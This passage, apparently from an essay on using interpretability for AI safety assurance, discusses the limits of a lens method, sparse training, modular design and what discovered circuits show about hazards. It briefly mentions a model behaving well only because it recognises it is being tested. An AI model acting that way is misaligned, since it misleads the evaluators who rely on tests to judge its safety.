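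Gurnee and colleagues say the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings in the first third of the model are mostly noise. Most of the model's features lie outside the part the lens can read, and the model can still produce fluent text when the researchers suppress that part. Analysts therefore learn much less when "trick" is missing from the readings than when it appears, which gives them a reason to investigate.

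Developers can also make a model easier to divide by changing how they train it. In late 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small language models with most of their connections forced to zero. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark in a line of code, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. But the sparse models needed far more computing power than ordinary models to reach the same ability, and were much less capable than current commercial models.

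A more direct approach is to choose the parts before training. A developer could build the stop-sign detector from one network that identifies a sign's shape and another that recognises its lettering, training each on its own labels. Engineers could then write a requirement for each network and test it separately, extending the chain of requirements down one level. The developer would have designed the division between the networks, though each network's internal behaviour would still be learned. Choosing the parts in advance is harder for a general-purpose model, because nobody has a list of the functions it needs.

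### What found parts can support today

These findings add little to coverage, because analysts define hazards as states of the whole system without needing to know a model's parts. Looking inside a model might occasionally suggest an unlisted hazard. More often it will reveal a new cause of a listed one, such as a model behaving well only because it has recognised a test.

The findings help most with exhaustiveness, although they can't establish it. Wang and colleagues knew from their circuit that GPT-2 small rules out the wrong name because it appears twice. So they wrote passages in which both names appear twice, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23% of them, compared with 0.7% of the original sentences. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these passages without the circuit, but the circuit gave them a reason to try them. Analysts can add such a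 cause to their list once a test confirms it, but they still can't tell how many causes remain, because the description doesn't cover all of the model's behaviour.

Sufficiency has the least support. A guarantee about a model would require the unexplained behaviour to be too small to cause the hazard, but nobody can convert a missing 13% of a margin, or 2% of a layer's contribution, into a probability of harm. The exact results are for networks like the one that computes XOR, which an engineer can check by testing all four combinations of inputs, without finding any parts. A good test for larger models would be to use the parts researchers have found to predict which unfamiliar inputs will make the model fail, and then count the failures they did not predict.
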